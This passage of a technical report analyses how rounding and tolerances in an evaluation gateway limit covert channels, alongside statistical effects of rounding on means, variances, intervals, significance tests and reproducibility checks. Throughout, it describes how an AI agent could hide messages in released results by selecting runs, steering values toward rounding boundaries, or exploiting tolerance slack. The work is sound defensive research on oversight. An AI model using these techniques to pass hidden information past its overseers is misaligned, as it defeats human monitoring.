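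Of these marks, MUSE is the most like an agent that chooses among honest runs. It generates two candidates for every row and keeps the one with the higher secret score, without altering any numbers. On the bean data, its score fell from 31 to 10 with one significant digit and to 1.9 with ten levels, so the coarser format hid the selection on that dataset. Two other datasets are weak evidence about rounding because they contain no continuous columns, and three of the marks scored exactly the same on them before and after truncation.

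Rounding often fails to remove a mark because many small changes add up. Suppose an agent raises every accuracy by 0.1 points and the gateway rounds to whole points. About one accuracy in ten crosses a boundary and moves by a whole point, so the average still rises by 0.1 points. That rise is 0.4 standard errors for 40 independent accuracies, which is too little to notice, but nearly 5 standard errors for 5,000. Random rounding would preserve the average shift exactly.

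None of these scores measures the full capacity of a table. Testing for a mark has only two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit, whether the score is 7 or 170. A failed detection doesn't prove that the capacity is zero, since another method might have succeeded.

*RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which the detector also had to identify the table's owner among 100,000 candidates. That conveys log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, far below the 266-bit ceiling for 40 accuracies in whole points. The mark is a relationship between columns, which a model trained on the table learns and reproduces in new data. On particle-physics and house-price data, it outperformed seven other marks, both in data generated by such a model and after direct changes to the table, such as added noise and deleted rows. The direct changes did not include truncation or coarser levels.

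### When the noise gives the answer away

Noise can also create an unintended leak. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to every answer, so that each answer is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. A parameter, ε, limits how far an answer can shift the odds. When ε is one millionth, the shift should be negligible.

Mironov's 2012 paper *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* showed that the lowest-order digits of released answers broke the differential privacy guarantee in all four publicly available general-purpose systems. The standard program for generating noise takes the logarithm of a random number and multiplies it by the scale of the noise. Because a computer can store only certain numbers, some noise values come up repeatedly and others never do. These gaps fall in different places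 when the true count is 100 than when it is 101, so a released answer that falls in a gap for one of those counts rules out that count.

At an ε of one millionth, a single answer ruled out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40 percent of the time. Making the noise larger didn't help, because the information was in the last digits. Mironov used the flaw to reconstruct an 18,000-record database with fewer than 1,000 queries to one of the systems. The total ε of those queries was less than one millionth.

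Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't fix the problem. If the noise is always a whole number, an answer of 70.4 still ends in .4 after the noise is added. Mironov gives a case in which two possible answers differ by half a rounding unit, so they have no released values in common and a single released value reveals which answer is true.

Rounding after adding the noise works, with a few precautions. The repaired version limits the true answer to a fixed range, adds the noise, rounds the sum to a multiple of a fixed unit and applies the limits again. The unit is the smallest power of two that is at least as large as the scale of the noise. The set of possible outputs is then the same for every database, and Mironov proved that the privacy guarantee holds almost unchanged as long as the program draws its random numbers at full precision and calculates the logarithm accurately. The rounding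 increases the variance of the noise by roughly 4 to 17 percent.

Mironov distinguishes this flaw from a deliberate covert channel because it can occur without a malicious program inside the system. A gateway could have the same flaw if it added noise to accuracies and printed every digit. He notes that methods based on whole numbers do not have this flaw, so a gateway that uses noise should round the result first and then add a whole number of rounding units.

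For example, a scheme could round each accuracy to a whole percentage and then add −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. There are 103 possible outputs and the noise has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so each number can carry at most log₂ 103 − 1.5 = 5.19 bits, or 207 for the table. An agent could send 203 of those bits without errors by using only every third percentage. Together, the rounding and noise add 28 percent to the variance. Plain rounding to the nearest multiple of 2.65 points adds about as much variance and limits the table to 210 bits, and it needs no secret key or record of past draws.

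## When does rounding bias means, variances and confidence intervals?

The effect of plain rounding on a statistic depends on when the rounding happens. If the gateway calculates an average from unrounded data and rounds only the result, the reported average is within Δ/2 of the unrounded one, whatever the data. If the gateway instead rounds every record (one measurement, such as the score of a single run) and someone outside calculates the average, the rounding errors may cancel out, or most of them may have the same sign.

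The limit of Δ/2 applies to the summary itself, and multiplying the summary also multiplies its error. *Accounting for Uncertainty When Estimating Counts* (Rivera, Cortes-Cubero and colleagues, 2021) studies totals that analysts rebuild from an average rounded to a whole number. If 10,000 periods average 0.4 events each, the average rounds to 0 and the rebuilt total is 0 instead of about 4,000. At 0.6 events per period, the rebuilt total is 10,000 instead of about 6,000. More data doesn't help, because the unrounded average settles closer to 0.4 or 0.6. The paper's corrections remove only part of the error, so a gateway should release the total itself if that is what people need.

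### The bias of a mean

In this section, σ is the spread of the individual records, not the standard error of a summary.

Suppose an agent times 1,000 identical training steps. The times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70.25 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gateway rounds each one to a whole millisecond. It reports about 84 percent as 70 and 16 percent as 71, so the rounded times average 70.16. This is 0.09 milliseconds below the true mean because far more of the measurements were rounded down than up.

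The size of this shift follows from the shape of the rounding error. As a record x rises from one permitted value to the next, its error falls steadily from 0 to −Δ/2, jumps to Δ/2 at the boundary between the two rounding intervals, and falls back to 0. This sawtooth repeats every Δ, so it is a sum of sine waves:

e(x) = (Δ/π) × [−sin(2πx/Δ) + ½ sin(4πx/Δ) − ⅓ sin(6πx/Δ) + …].

The bias of the mean is the average of e(x) over all records. For a normal distribution with mean μ, averaging the first wave gives the same wave at μ, multiplied by exp(−2π²σ²/Δ²). The later waves shrink much faster, which leaves

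bias ≈ −(Δ/π) sin(2πμ/Δ) exp(−2π²σ²/Δ²).

*Sample variance of rounded variables* (An, 2021) derives the full series. The bias is zero when μ is on a permitted value or halfway between two, and close to its largest when μ is a quarter of a unit from a permitted value. The table gives the bias at that point.

| Spread of the records | Bias of the mean | Records needed for the bias to equal one standard error |
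|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.0000000009Δ | more than 10^18 |
| Δ/2 | 0.002Δ | about 64,000 |
| Δ/3 | 0.036Δ | about 150 |
| Δ/4 | 0.093Δ | about 16 |

The bias is negligible for most purposes when σ is at least Δ/2, and it grows quickly below that. When the records spread over several rounding intervals, about as many round up as down, so their errors largely cancel. Random rounding would cancel the errors in the same way at any spread, but it would add variance.

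The last row shows the training steps. The rounded times have a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds, so the standard error of their mean is 0.37/√1,000, or 0.012, and the bias is about 8 standard errors. A typical 95 percent confidence interval would run from 70.13 to 70.18 milliseconds, and such intervals would almost never contain the true mean of 70.25. Collecting more data narrows the interval without reducing the bias, so with 4,000 steps the standard error would halve and the bias would be 16 standard errors.

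The rapid fall in bias as σ grows is a property of the normal distribution. An also analyzes the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, and for which the bias shrinks only in proportion to (Δ/σ)². When σ equals Δ, the bias is still about 0.015Δ for a mean a quarter-unit from a permitted value, or 1.4 standard errors with 10,000 records. Running times and prediction errors often have sharp peaks and long tails, so a gateway that releases many such records needs a wider margin than the table suggests.

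### Sheppard's correction

Rounding also adds Δ²/12 to the variance of the records, as it does for a single result, if the rounding errors are evenly spread and unrelated to the records. Sheppard's correction subtracts this amount from the variance of the rounded records to estimate the variance before rounding. According to *Probabilistic Rounding and Sheppard's Correction*, the correction is very precise when the distribution is smooth enough, and a more general version covers other kinds of rounding, including some random ones.

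The correction is for estimating the spread of the original records. It doesn't apply to the standard error of a mean calculated from rounded records, because the rounding errors add to that mean's uncertainty.

Sheppard's correction can fail in a small experiment. An agent trains a model with five seeds and gets accuracies of 71.2, 71.4, 70.9, 71.3 and 71.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Rounded to whole points, all five become 71 and their variance is zero. Sheppard's correction turns this into −0.083, which is impossible for a variance. From the rounded scores, a reader can conclude only that each accuracy lies between 70.5 and 71.5, so their standard deviation is at most 0.55 points.

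Large samples can fail in the same way. The table gives the variance for a very large number of normally distributed records, in units of Δ², before and after the correction.

| Spread of the records | True variance | Mean on a permitted value: rounded, then corrected | Mean halfway between two: rounded, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 1.000 | 1.083, then 1.000 | 1.083, then 1.000 |
| Δ/2 | 0.250 | 0.325, then 0.242 | 0.341, then 0.258 |
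| Δ/4 | 0.063 | 0.046, then −0.038 | 0.250, then 0.167 |

When σ is Δ/2, the correction reduces an error of 30 to 36 percent to about 3 percent. When σ is Δ/4, it gives either a negative variance or one that is 2.7 times too large. *Using measurements with large round-off errors for interval estimation* also treats rounding as large when σ is below Δ/2.

Someone who has only the rounded records can't always tell which case applies. In the bottom right cell, the corrected standard deviation is 0.41Δ, which doesn't look alarming, but the true one is 0.25Δ. The gateway can check σ directly because it has the unrounded data.

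The correction can also fail for data with sharp limits, however widely the data are spread. If records are spread evenly over a range whose ends fall on boundaries between rounding intervals, rounding lowers their variance by Δ²/12 instead of raising it, and Sheppard's correction doubles the error. If the ends fall on permitted values, rounding raises the variance by Δ²/6, twice what the correction removes. An shows that the correction is right on average over all positions of the range. The error matters little when the range covers many rounding units, because Δ²/12 is then a tiny share of the variance.

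### Confidence intervals from rounded records

The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a mean is calculated from the sample mean and standard deviation, so rounding errors in either affect it. Lee and Vardeman (2001), in *Interval Estimation of a Normal Process Mean from Rounded Data*, warned that when methods ignore severe rounding, their intervals contain the true mean at a rate very different from the stated confidence level.

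In *Interval Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, Witkovský and Wimmer (2009) simulated 10,000 samples of normal data for each combination of sample size, spread and true mean, rounded the records, and counted how often the usual confidence interval contained the true mean. The table gives their results for a true mean 0.2Δ from a permitted value.

| Spread of the records | 5 records | 10 records | 30 records |
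|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1Δ | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.3Δ | 46% | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5Δ | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| 1.0Δ | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The usual interval often fails in small samples because all the records round to the same value, which leaves it with no width, and it fails in large samples because of the bias. By the formula above, the 69 percent in the second row would drop to about 1 percent with 1,000 records. The interval is reliable in the last row, and nearly so when σ is half of Δ and there are at least ten records.

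Witkovský and Wimmer tested a simple correction by Willink. If there are at least four records and all are equal, it uses Δ²/12 as the squared standard error of the mean. If the records take two neighbouring values, it raises the standard error when the usual one looks too small. Otherwise it keeps the usual interval. For the five seeds, the correction gives an interval from 70.2 to 71.8 percent, compared with 70.9 to 71.4 from the unrounded scores. The corrected interval contained the true mean at least 93 percent of the time in every case they tested. A more complicated method, which simulates the means and spreads that could have produced the rounded data, was similarly reliable and usually gave narrower intervals.

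### Treating each value as an interval

A more general approach uses what the rounded number actually says, which is that the record was somewhere in its rounding interval. If the records are normal, the probability of the reported value x is

P(x) = Φ((x + Δ/2 − μ)/σ) − Φ((x − Δ/2 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, and the best estimates are the values of μ and σ that make it largest. Vardeman and Lee (2005), in *Likelihood-based statistical estimation from quantized data*, argue for this method over formulas that treat rounded numbers as exact. Schneeweiss, Komlos and Ahmad (2010), in *Symmetric and asymmetric rounding*, review it alongside Sheppard's correction.

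Fitting a normal distribution to the rounded counts can remove nearly all of the bias in the training-step example. Suppose that 840 of the 1,000 times are reported as 70 milliseconds, 159 as 71 and one as 69. In a normal distribution with 15.9 percent of records above 70.5 and 0.1 percent below 69.5, the upper boundary is 1.0 standard deviations above the mean and the lower one is 3.1 below it. The boundaries are 1 millisecond apart, so 4.1 standard deviations equal 1 millisecond. This gives a σ of 0.24 and a mean of 70.26, very close to the true 0.25 and 70.25.

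The estimate depends heavily on the single time reported as 69. If five times had been reported as 69, the estimated mean would be about 70.22. If none had, the method would have no unique answer, because a narrower distribution closer to 70.5 would always fit slightly better. With these settings, about a quarter of repeats would contain no 69s. The calculation also relies on the normal distribution being accurate three standard deviations from the mean, which few researchers can check.

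Witkovský and Wimmer found that the simplest intervals based on this likelihood work poorly in small samples, because they use an approximation that becomes accurate only with many records. With σ equal to 0.3Δ, 30 records and a true mean 0.3Δ from a permitted value, the intervals contained the true mean only 1.4 percent of the time. Even with σ equal to Δ, they contained it only about 75 to 80 percent of the time when there were five records. In a dissertation, Lee (2001) found that likelihood methods work well on rounded data after some modifications. The dissertation also covers records that come in groups, such as several runs of each of several configurations, where an analyst wants to separate variation within groups from variation between them.

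No method can recover information that rounding has completely removed. Five reported scores of 71 are equally consistent with five unrounded scores of 70.8 and with five of 71.2.

### Ties and uneven spacing

The formulas so far assume that records can take any value. Test scores can't, and some of them fall exactly halfway between two permitted values. On a test with 1,000 questions, accuracies are multiples of 0.1 points, so about one score in ten ends in .5. If halves round up, the ten possible final digits produce these errors, in tenths of a point:

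| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

When scores with one decimal place are rounded to whole points, with halves rounded up, the errors for final digits 1 to 4 cancel those for 6 to 9 if all digits are equally common. The error for 5 remains and raises the mean by 0.05 points. Janson (2025) shows more generally, in *Rounding of Discrete Variables*, that when a rounding unit Δ contains an even number q of equally spaced possible values, rounding halves up adds Δ/(2q) to the mean, apart from terms that usually become small when the records are widely spread. When q is odd, ties can't occur and this bias disappears.

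On a test with 200 questions, scores are multiples of half a point, so q is 2 and rounding to whole points produces a bias of a quarter of a point. With 500 questions, q is 5 and there is no bias. A gateway could also avoid the bias on a test with 1,000 questions by rounding to the nearest half-point, which makes q 5. If the scores of every configuration are widely spread, the bias is the same for each, so it largely cancels when they are compared.

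Janson's formulas also reduce Sheppard's correction from Δ²/12 to (Δ²/12)(1 − 1/q²). When scores are rounded to whole points, the reduction is 1 percent for 1,000 questions and 25 percent for 200.

The usual remedy for ties is to round them to the even neighbour, so that 70.5 becomes 70 and 71.5 becomes 72. If ties round up as often as they round down, the errors cancel. This method is the default in the standard for floating-point arithmetic (Higham, *What is rounding*, 2020), but not all software uses it. According to the documentation of scrutiny, a package for the statistical language R, Python's standard function rounds ties to even, while a function in the statistics program SPSS rounds them away from zero. The gateway's rule therefore has to specify how to round ties.

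Rounding to significant digits creates a different problem, because the permitted values are unevenly spaced. With two significant digits, the spacing increases from 0.1 to 1 at 10, so every value between 9.95 and 10.5 is reported as 10. If records are evenly spread over this interval, their true average is 10.225. A metric that clusters around 10, such as an error rate in percent, will therefore be reported slightly too low on average.

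Chen (2020), in *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets*, proved that for reasonably smooth distributions, rounding biases the mean by at most a constant times ε², where ε is the largest relative rounding error. Individual errors can be proportional to ε, but they nearly cancel within most rounding intervals. The remaining bias comes from the slope of the distribution and from places where the spacing changes. Keeping one more significant digit divides ε by 10, which lowers the limit by a factor of 100. The result also covers the mean of the squares, and hence the variance. A fixed rounding step Δ is still easier to analyse, because the bias then depends only on the ratio σ/Δ.

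### Ratios and significance tests

Rounding distorts results more when researchers divide one rounded number by another. For example, they often divide an estimated effect by its standard error and call the effect statistically significant at the 5 percent level if the ratio is at least 1.96.

If a paper reports an effect of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, both rounded to two decimals, the ratio of effect to standard error appears to be 3. But the effect could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035 and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.025/0.015 = 1.7, which would not be significant, or as high as 0.035/0.005 = 7, which would be very strong evidence. A meta-analysis typically weights each study by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so this study's weight could vary by a factor of (0.015/0.005)² = 9.

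Kranz and Pütz (2022), in *Methods Matter*, investigated this problem. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes had collected test results from economics articles and found signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. One sign was a cluster of ratios of estimates to their standard errors just above 1.96. Rounding can produce such a cluster without misconduct, because coarsely rounded results often give a ratio of exactly 2, as in 0.02/0.01 or 0.04/0.02, when some of the unrounded ratios are below 1.96.

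Kranz and Pütz dropped the results that were too coarse to classify. Their online appendix proves how precise a standard error must be. If s is the standard error counted in units of its last digit, so that 0.01 counts as 1 and 0.037 as 37, then the reported and true ratios are certain to lie on the same side of a threshold τ when

s ≥ (1 + τ) / (2|z − τ|),

where z is the reported ratio. For a ratio of 2 and a threshold of 1.96, this gives 2.96/0.08 = 37. For a ratio of 3, s only has to be 2. Two digits of the standard error are therefore sometimes too few near the threshold, while one digit is usually enough far from it.

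After this adjustment for rounding, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5 percent level disappeared for difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time between a group affected by a policy and one that isn't. It remained for instrumental-variable studies, which estimate a treatment's effect using an outside factor that influences who receives it. Results at the 1 and 10 percent levels changed little. In a reply with the same title, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) described the finding that disappeared as their shakiest, and pointed out that the cluster in difference-in-differences studies was now larger at the 10 percent level.

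The appendix also tests several remedies on simulated data with realistic rounding. Of the true ratios near 1.96, exactly half were above that value in one scenario and 65 percent in the other.

| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval, true share 50% | Coverage, true share 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rounding | 10.2% | 38.8% |
| Drop results with s below 37 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Add random digits once | 95.0% | 66.8% |
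| Add random digits 100 times and take the median | 97.1% | 69.0% |

Adding random digits, which economists call derounding, works in the first scenario because it spreads the ratios evenly around the threshold, which matches their true distribution. In the second scenario, it pulls the estimated share towards 50 percent and hides part of the effect. Dropping coarse results avoids this bias but discards data, which widened the confidence intervals in the real dataset by about 25 percent on average.

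*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that dropping results is valid if the rounding unit is unrelated to the chance error in the result, given the true effect. A gateway that fixes Δ before the experiment satisfies this condition, but an agent that chose the number of decimals after seeing its results could violate it.

The problem doesn't arise if the gateway calculates the ratio of the effect to its standard error. This ratio has a sampling error of about 1 by construction, so rounding it to one decimal adds less than 0.1 percent to its variance. Limiting it to the range from −10 to 10 leaves 201 possible values, or 7.7 bits. If the decision depends on the threshold, the gateway should apply the threshold before rounding and report a separate yes or no, because 1.95 and 1.97 both round to 2.0.

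Rounding can also create false interactions between conditions. Suppose a model's average answer on a five-point scale is 3.0. Changing either of two details in the prompt raises it to 3.3, and changing both raises it to 3.6, so the effects add. Rounded to whole numbers, the four averages are 3, 3, 3 and 4, and it looks as though the details matter only when both are changed.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which presents a method for auditing language models, found such false interactions in simulated answers on whole-number scales. Its test flagged an interaction in 20 percent of datasets where the researchers had planted none. Counting interactions created by the rounding itself as errors too raises the figure to 40 percent. A gateway that releases an interaction should calculate it from unrounded averages, just as it should subtract two scores before rounding their difference.

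### Rounding the limits of a confidence interval

Rounding each limit of a confidence interval to the nearest permitted value can make the interval too narrow. For an accuracy of 70.4 percent on 1,000 questions, the 95 percent interval runs from 67.6 to 73.2. Rounded to whole points, it becomes 68 to 73. Outward rounding moves the lower limit down and the upper limit up, which gives 67 to 74. The reported interval then always contains the original one, so it is at least as likely to contain the true accuracy.

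With a standard error of 1.45 points, rounding to the nearest whole point can lower the coverage of a 95 percent interval to about 93.6 percent, depending on the true accuracy. Outward rounding raises coverage to at least 97 percent but makes the interval wider. Each limit moves by half the rounding unit Δ on average, so the interval widens by Δ on average and by almost 2Δ at most. For the accuracies in the example, the average increase in width is 18 percent with whole points and 9 percent with half-points.

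Rounding an interval outward can hide a real difference. In the earlier comparison of two configurations, B was better than A by 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.63, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.37 to 2.83. Rounding outward to whole points or half-points gives 0 to 3, which no longer excludes zero. Rounding outward to tenths gives 0.3 to 2.9, which still excludes it. Interval limits for a precise comparison therefore need a smaller rounding step Δ than a single accuracy does.

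Confidence limits can also reveal some of the detail that rounding removed from the score beside them. An accuracy reported as 70 could be from 69.5 to 70.4. If the gateway also releases the limits rounded outward, they are 66 and 73 for scores up to 69.8, 67 and 73 for scores from 69.9 to 70.1, and 67 and 74 for scores from 70.2 to 70.4. A reader can therefore tell which of the three ranges the score is in, so the limits can carry up to 1.58 extra bits per row, or 63 bits for 40 such rows.

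For a simple accuracy, the gateway can omit the confidence limits as well as the standard error, because a reader can calculate them. For a score of 70, the reader takes the 95 percent margin of about 2.8 points and adds half a rounding unit on each side, which gives 66.7 to 73.3. This interval is about as wide as outward rounding would make it on average, and the gateway releases no additional information.

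### Calculate first, round once

The gateway can avoid most of these problems by rounding only at the end, as is usually advised. The table shows the difference for the training steps and the five seeds. The ceilings allow for values from 0 to 100 and standard deviations up to 1 millisecond or 5 points.

| Data and order | Mean | Standard deviation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, rounded first | 70.16 | 0.37 | 6,658 bits |
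| 1,000 training steps, calculated first | 70.25 | 0.25 | 20 bits |
| Five seeds, rounded first | 71 | 0 | 33 bits |
| Five seeds, calculated first | 71.2 | 0.2 | 16 bits |

Calculating the statistics before rounding gives more accurate results and lets out less information, even though the released figures have more decimals. The standard error of the mean training time is only 0.008 milliseconds, which justifies two decimals. The gateway also releases two numbers instead of a thousand.

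Rounding in several stages can also cause errors. If a program stores 70.46 as 70.5 and the gateway then rounds halves up, the reported value is 71, although 70.46 is closer to 70. Higham points out that rounding ties to even prevents one tie from leading to another, since the last digit is then even and can't be 5. But rounding ties to even doesn't always prevent this error, because 71.46 still becomes 71.5 and then 72. The gateway should therefore read the original values, not the figures the agent's program prints.

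Some outside researchers will still need individual records, for example to try an unplanned analysis. In that case, Δ should be at most twice the spread of the records, and smaller if their distribution has a sharp peak. The gateway should also publish Δ and its rule for ties with the table, because interval likelihood requires the exact limits of each rounding interval.

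## What does rounding do to checks that a result can be reproduced?

The simplest way to check a released table is to run the experiment again and compare the numbers. Rounding hides most of the small differences between honest runs, but when two runs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, it turns a tiny difference into a whole rounding unit. A gateway that accepts such mismatches lets the agent choose between several values, and that choice can carry a message.

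### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two numbers first gives 0, because the format can't store −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. The order of addition can also change on a single GPU. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a server handles several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how it adds the numbers. A model's answer to one question can therefore depend on how many other questions arrived at the same time.

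Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four tests and three types of GPU, always taking the most likely token. The text differed between at least two GPU types on 31 to 100 percent of the problems, depending on the model and test.

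Scores still change, but less than texts do, because different texts often reach the same answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), as cited by Cooper and colleagues, reports that accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 mathematics problems, varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of hardware and settings.

Some differences come from changes in the input rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt for Llama-3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, includes the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the new date alone caused differences on up to 38 percent of the prompts.

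AI agents vary more, since each action affects what they do next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well agents repair software. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with random sampling of tokens turned off. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeat runs of one agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index, and half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

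Training has the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU. On another type, the same data, seed and software produced a different model, and the two models diverged further as training continued. Changing the order of the training data, as a new seed usually does, changed the model much more than changing the GPU did.

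### Small differences near a boundary

Suppose two runs give values that differ by δ, which is smaller than the rounding unit Δ. They round to different values if a boundary lies between them. Boundaries are Δ apart, so if the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in its rounding interval, this happens with probability

δ/Δ.

When δ/Δ is 0.01, a single number matches 99 percent of the time. But a table of 100 such numbers, if they are independent, has at least one mismatch with probability

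1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

In the example with 40 configurations, suppose a rerun changes each accuracy by one question, or 0.1 points. With rounding to whole points, δ/Δ is 0.1, so about four of the 40 rounded numbers will differ, and the whole table will match 1.5 percent of the time.

If the runs vary randomly with standard deviation s, two of them differ by 1.13s on average. With a rounding unit of Δ, the chance that they round to different values is about 1.13s/Δ, as long as this is small. Keeping that chance to 1 percent therefore requires a rounding unit 113 times as large as s. For the agent in *AgentLens*, that would be 106 points on a 100-point index. With a more reasonable unit of 1 point, two honest runs would round to different values about 71 percent of the time.

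Coarser rounding makes mismatches rarer but never eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in the choice of tokens. Near a tie, the share of tokens that could change is proportional to the numerical noise, so reducing the noise tenfold also reduces the number of changed tokens tenfold. One remedy, LayerCast, does the arithmetic in 32 bits instead of 16. It reduced the typical noise by a factor of more than a thousand, but with some models and tests, up to 0.51 percent of the problems still produced different text.

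### The capacity of a tolerance

The usual remedy is a tolerance, the largest difference that a checker still accepts as agreement. Suppose the gateway recomputes a result, rounds it, and accepts the agent's rounded figure if the two differ by at most T. The agent can then report any of 2⌊T/Δ⌋ + 1 values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The tolerance therefore leaves up to

log₂(2⌊T/Δ⌋ + 1) bits

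per number. Accepting a difference of one rounding unit allows three values, the recomputed one and its two neighbours, which can carry 1.58 bits.

| Tolerance | Rounding unit | Accepted values | Bits per number | Bits for 40 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 3 | 1.58 | 63 |
| 4 points | 1 point | 9 | 3.17 | 127 |
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 21 | 4.39 | 176 |

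A gateway would need a tolerance of about 4 points to accept 96 percent of honest reruns of an agent whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The tolerance and the rounding unit have to be set together because, as the last row of the table shows, the agent has more values to choose from if the gateway reports more decimals but keeps the same tolerance.

The gateway can reduce the covert capacity by using its own unrounded result. If it knows that honest runs differ by at most δ, it can accept only the values that its result could round to after a shift of at most δ. When δ is less than half the rounding unit Δ, two values qualify if the result is within δ of a rounding boundary, and one qualifies otherwise. The first case has probability 2δ/Δ, so the average capacity is 2δ/Δ bits per number. For accuracies that may change by one question, this is 0.2 bits each, or 8 bits for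 the table, compared with 63 bits under a tolerance of one rounding unit. The gateway still accepts every honest run. However, an agent that could steer its results towards the boundaries could send up to 1 bit per number, or 40 bits in total.

This rule requires a good estimate of δ. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of setting tolerances for individual operations inside a neural network: using the worst rounding error that the floating-point standard allows, and using differences measured across four types of GPU. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. In the tests, they caused no false alarms and stopped every attempt to manipulate the output, while up to 2.4 percent of attempts succeeded under the worst-case tolerances. If a tolerance covers many reportable values, making it 100 to 1,000 times tighter removes about 7 to 10 bits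 per number.

Badash and colleagues criticise approaches that assume the differences between machines are small enough to ignore, because nobody has shown that this assumption is safe when someone deliberately exploits those differences. A gateway has to guard against such exploitation, so it should measure δ on its own machines rather than accept the agent's estimate.

### Releasing the gateway's own value

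A gateway that has recomputed a result can release its own value, rounded once, instead of the agent's. It then needs no tolerance for differences between the two figures, and the agent can't choose between neighbouring values. This is as close as a results table can come to Lampson's masking, although the agent may still choose which runs to submit.

The gateway can still compare the two figures internally and investigate large differences. It shouldn't publish each outcome, because an agent that can cause mismatches on purpose could use them to send one bit per row. The recomputation should also run on a machine that the agent can't use. Otherwise the agent might change the batch sizes, which can change how results close to a boundary are rounded.

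The compute needed for a check depends on how much the gateway repeats. Counting correct answers in a saved file takes little compute and always gives the same total. Generating the answers again takes about as much compute as the original test, and retraining the model takes as much as the original training. For most tables, the gateway can recompute every score from saved answers and regenerate the answers for a random sample of rows. An agent that tampered with the saved answers in other rows could escape detection, so the sample has to be unpredictable and large enough to make tampering risky.

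People outside the sealed environment can use any tolerance they like, because their check can't change a number that has already been released. They should compare their own unrounded result with the released value and allow a difference of up to Δ/2 + δ, where Δ/2 covers rounding and δ covers the difference between honest runs.

Another option is to remove the numerical noise itself. Cooper and colleagues wrote ReproFuse, a system that fixes the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. These layers then gave identical results on all three types of GPU. In complete tests, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test produced the same text everywhere. The other differed on one problem, because ReproFuse doesn't control the order of additions in one component. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

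Badash and colleagues left the GPU's calculations unchanged and worked out how to reproduce them on an ordinary processor. Their program matched every matrix multiplication they tested, bit for bit, on three generations of GPU. Checking a result this way requires knowing only which GPU produced it. The method covers matrix multiplication but not every operation in a model. Where it applies, δ is zero, so the gateway can require an exact match.

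### A shared random grid

Theorists have studied how to make two runs agree even when they use different data. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) call a method ρ-reproducible if two runs that use fresh samples but share the same random numbers give exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ.

Their method for estimating an average first computes an ordinary estimate from the sample. It then shifts the whole grid of rounding intervals by a random offset and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. This is subtractive dither with the same offset for both runs.

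The offset matters because the formula δ/Δ relies on the assumption that the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in its rounding interval. With a fixed grid, this assumption can be badly wrong. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 70.5 percent, about half of all runs round to 70 and half to 71, however many questions the test has. A random offset makes the formula correct for every true accuracy.

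Suppose each estimate is within τ of the true value. Two estimates then differ by at most 2τ, so they fall in different intervals with probability at most 2τ/Δ. Making this probability ten times smaller without increasing Δ requires estimates that are ten times as precise, which takes 100 times as much data. The data needed to keep the probability at ρ grows as 1/ρ². Impagliazzo and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound, so every method needs nearly this much data.

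In an AI evaluation with a rounding unit of 1 point and a true accuracy near 70 percent, two runs on different questions would need about 267,000 questions each for their rounded results to match 90 percent of the time. To match 99 percent of the time, they would need about 27 million each. If both runs use the same questions, only the noise between runs matters, and the random offset may require no extra data.

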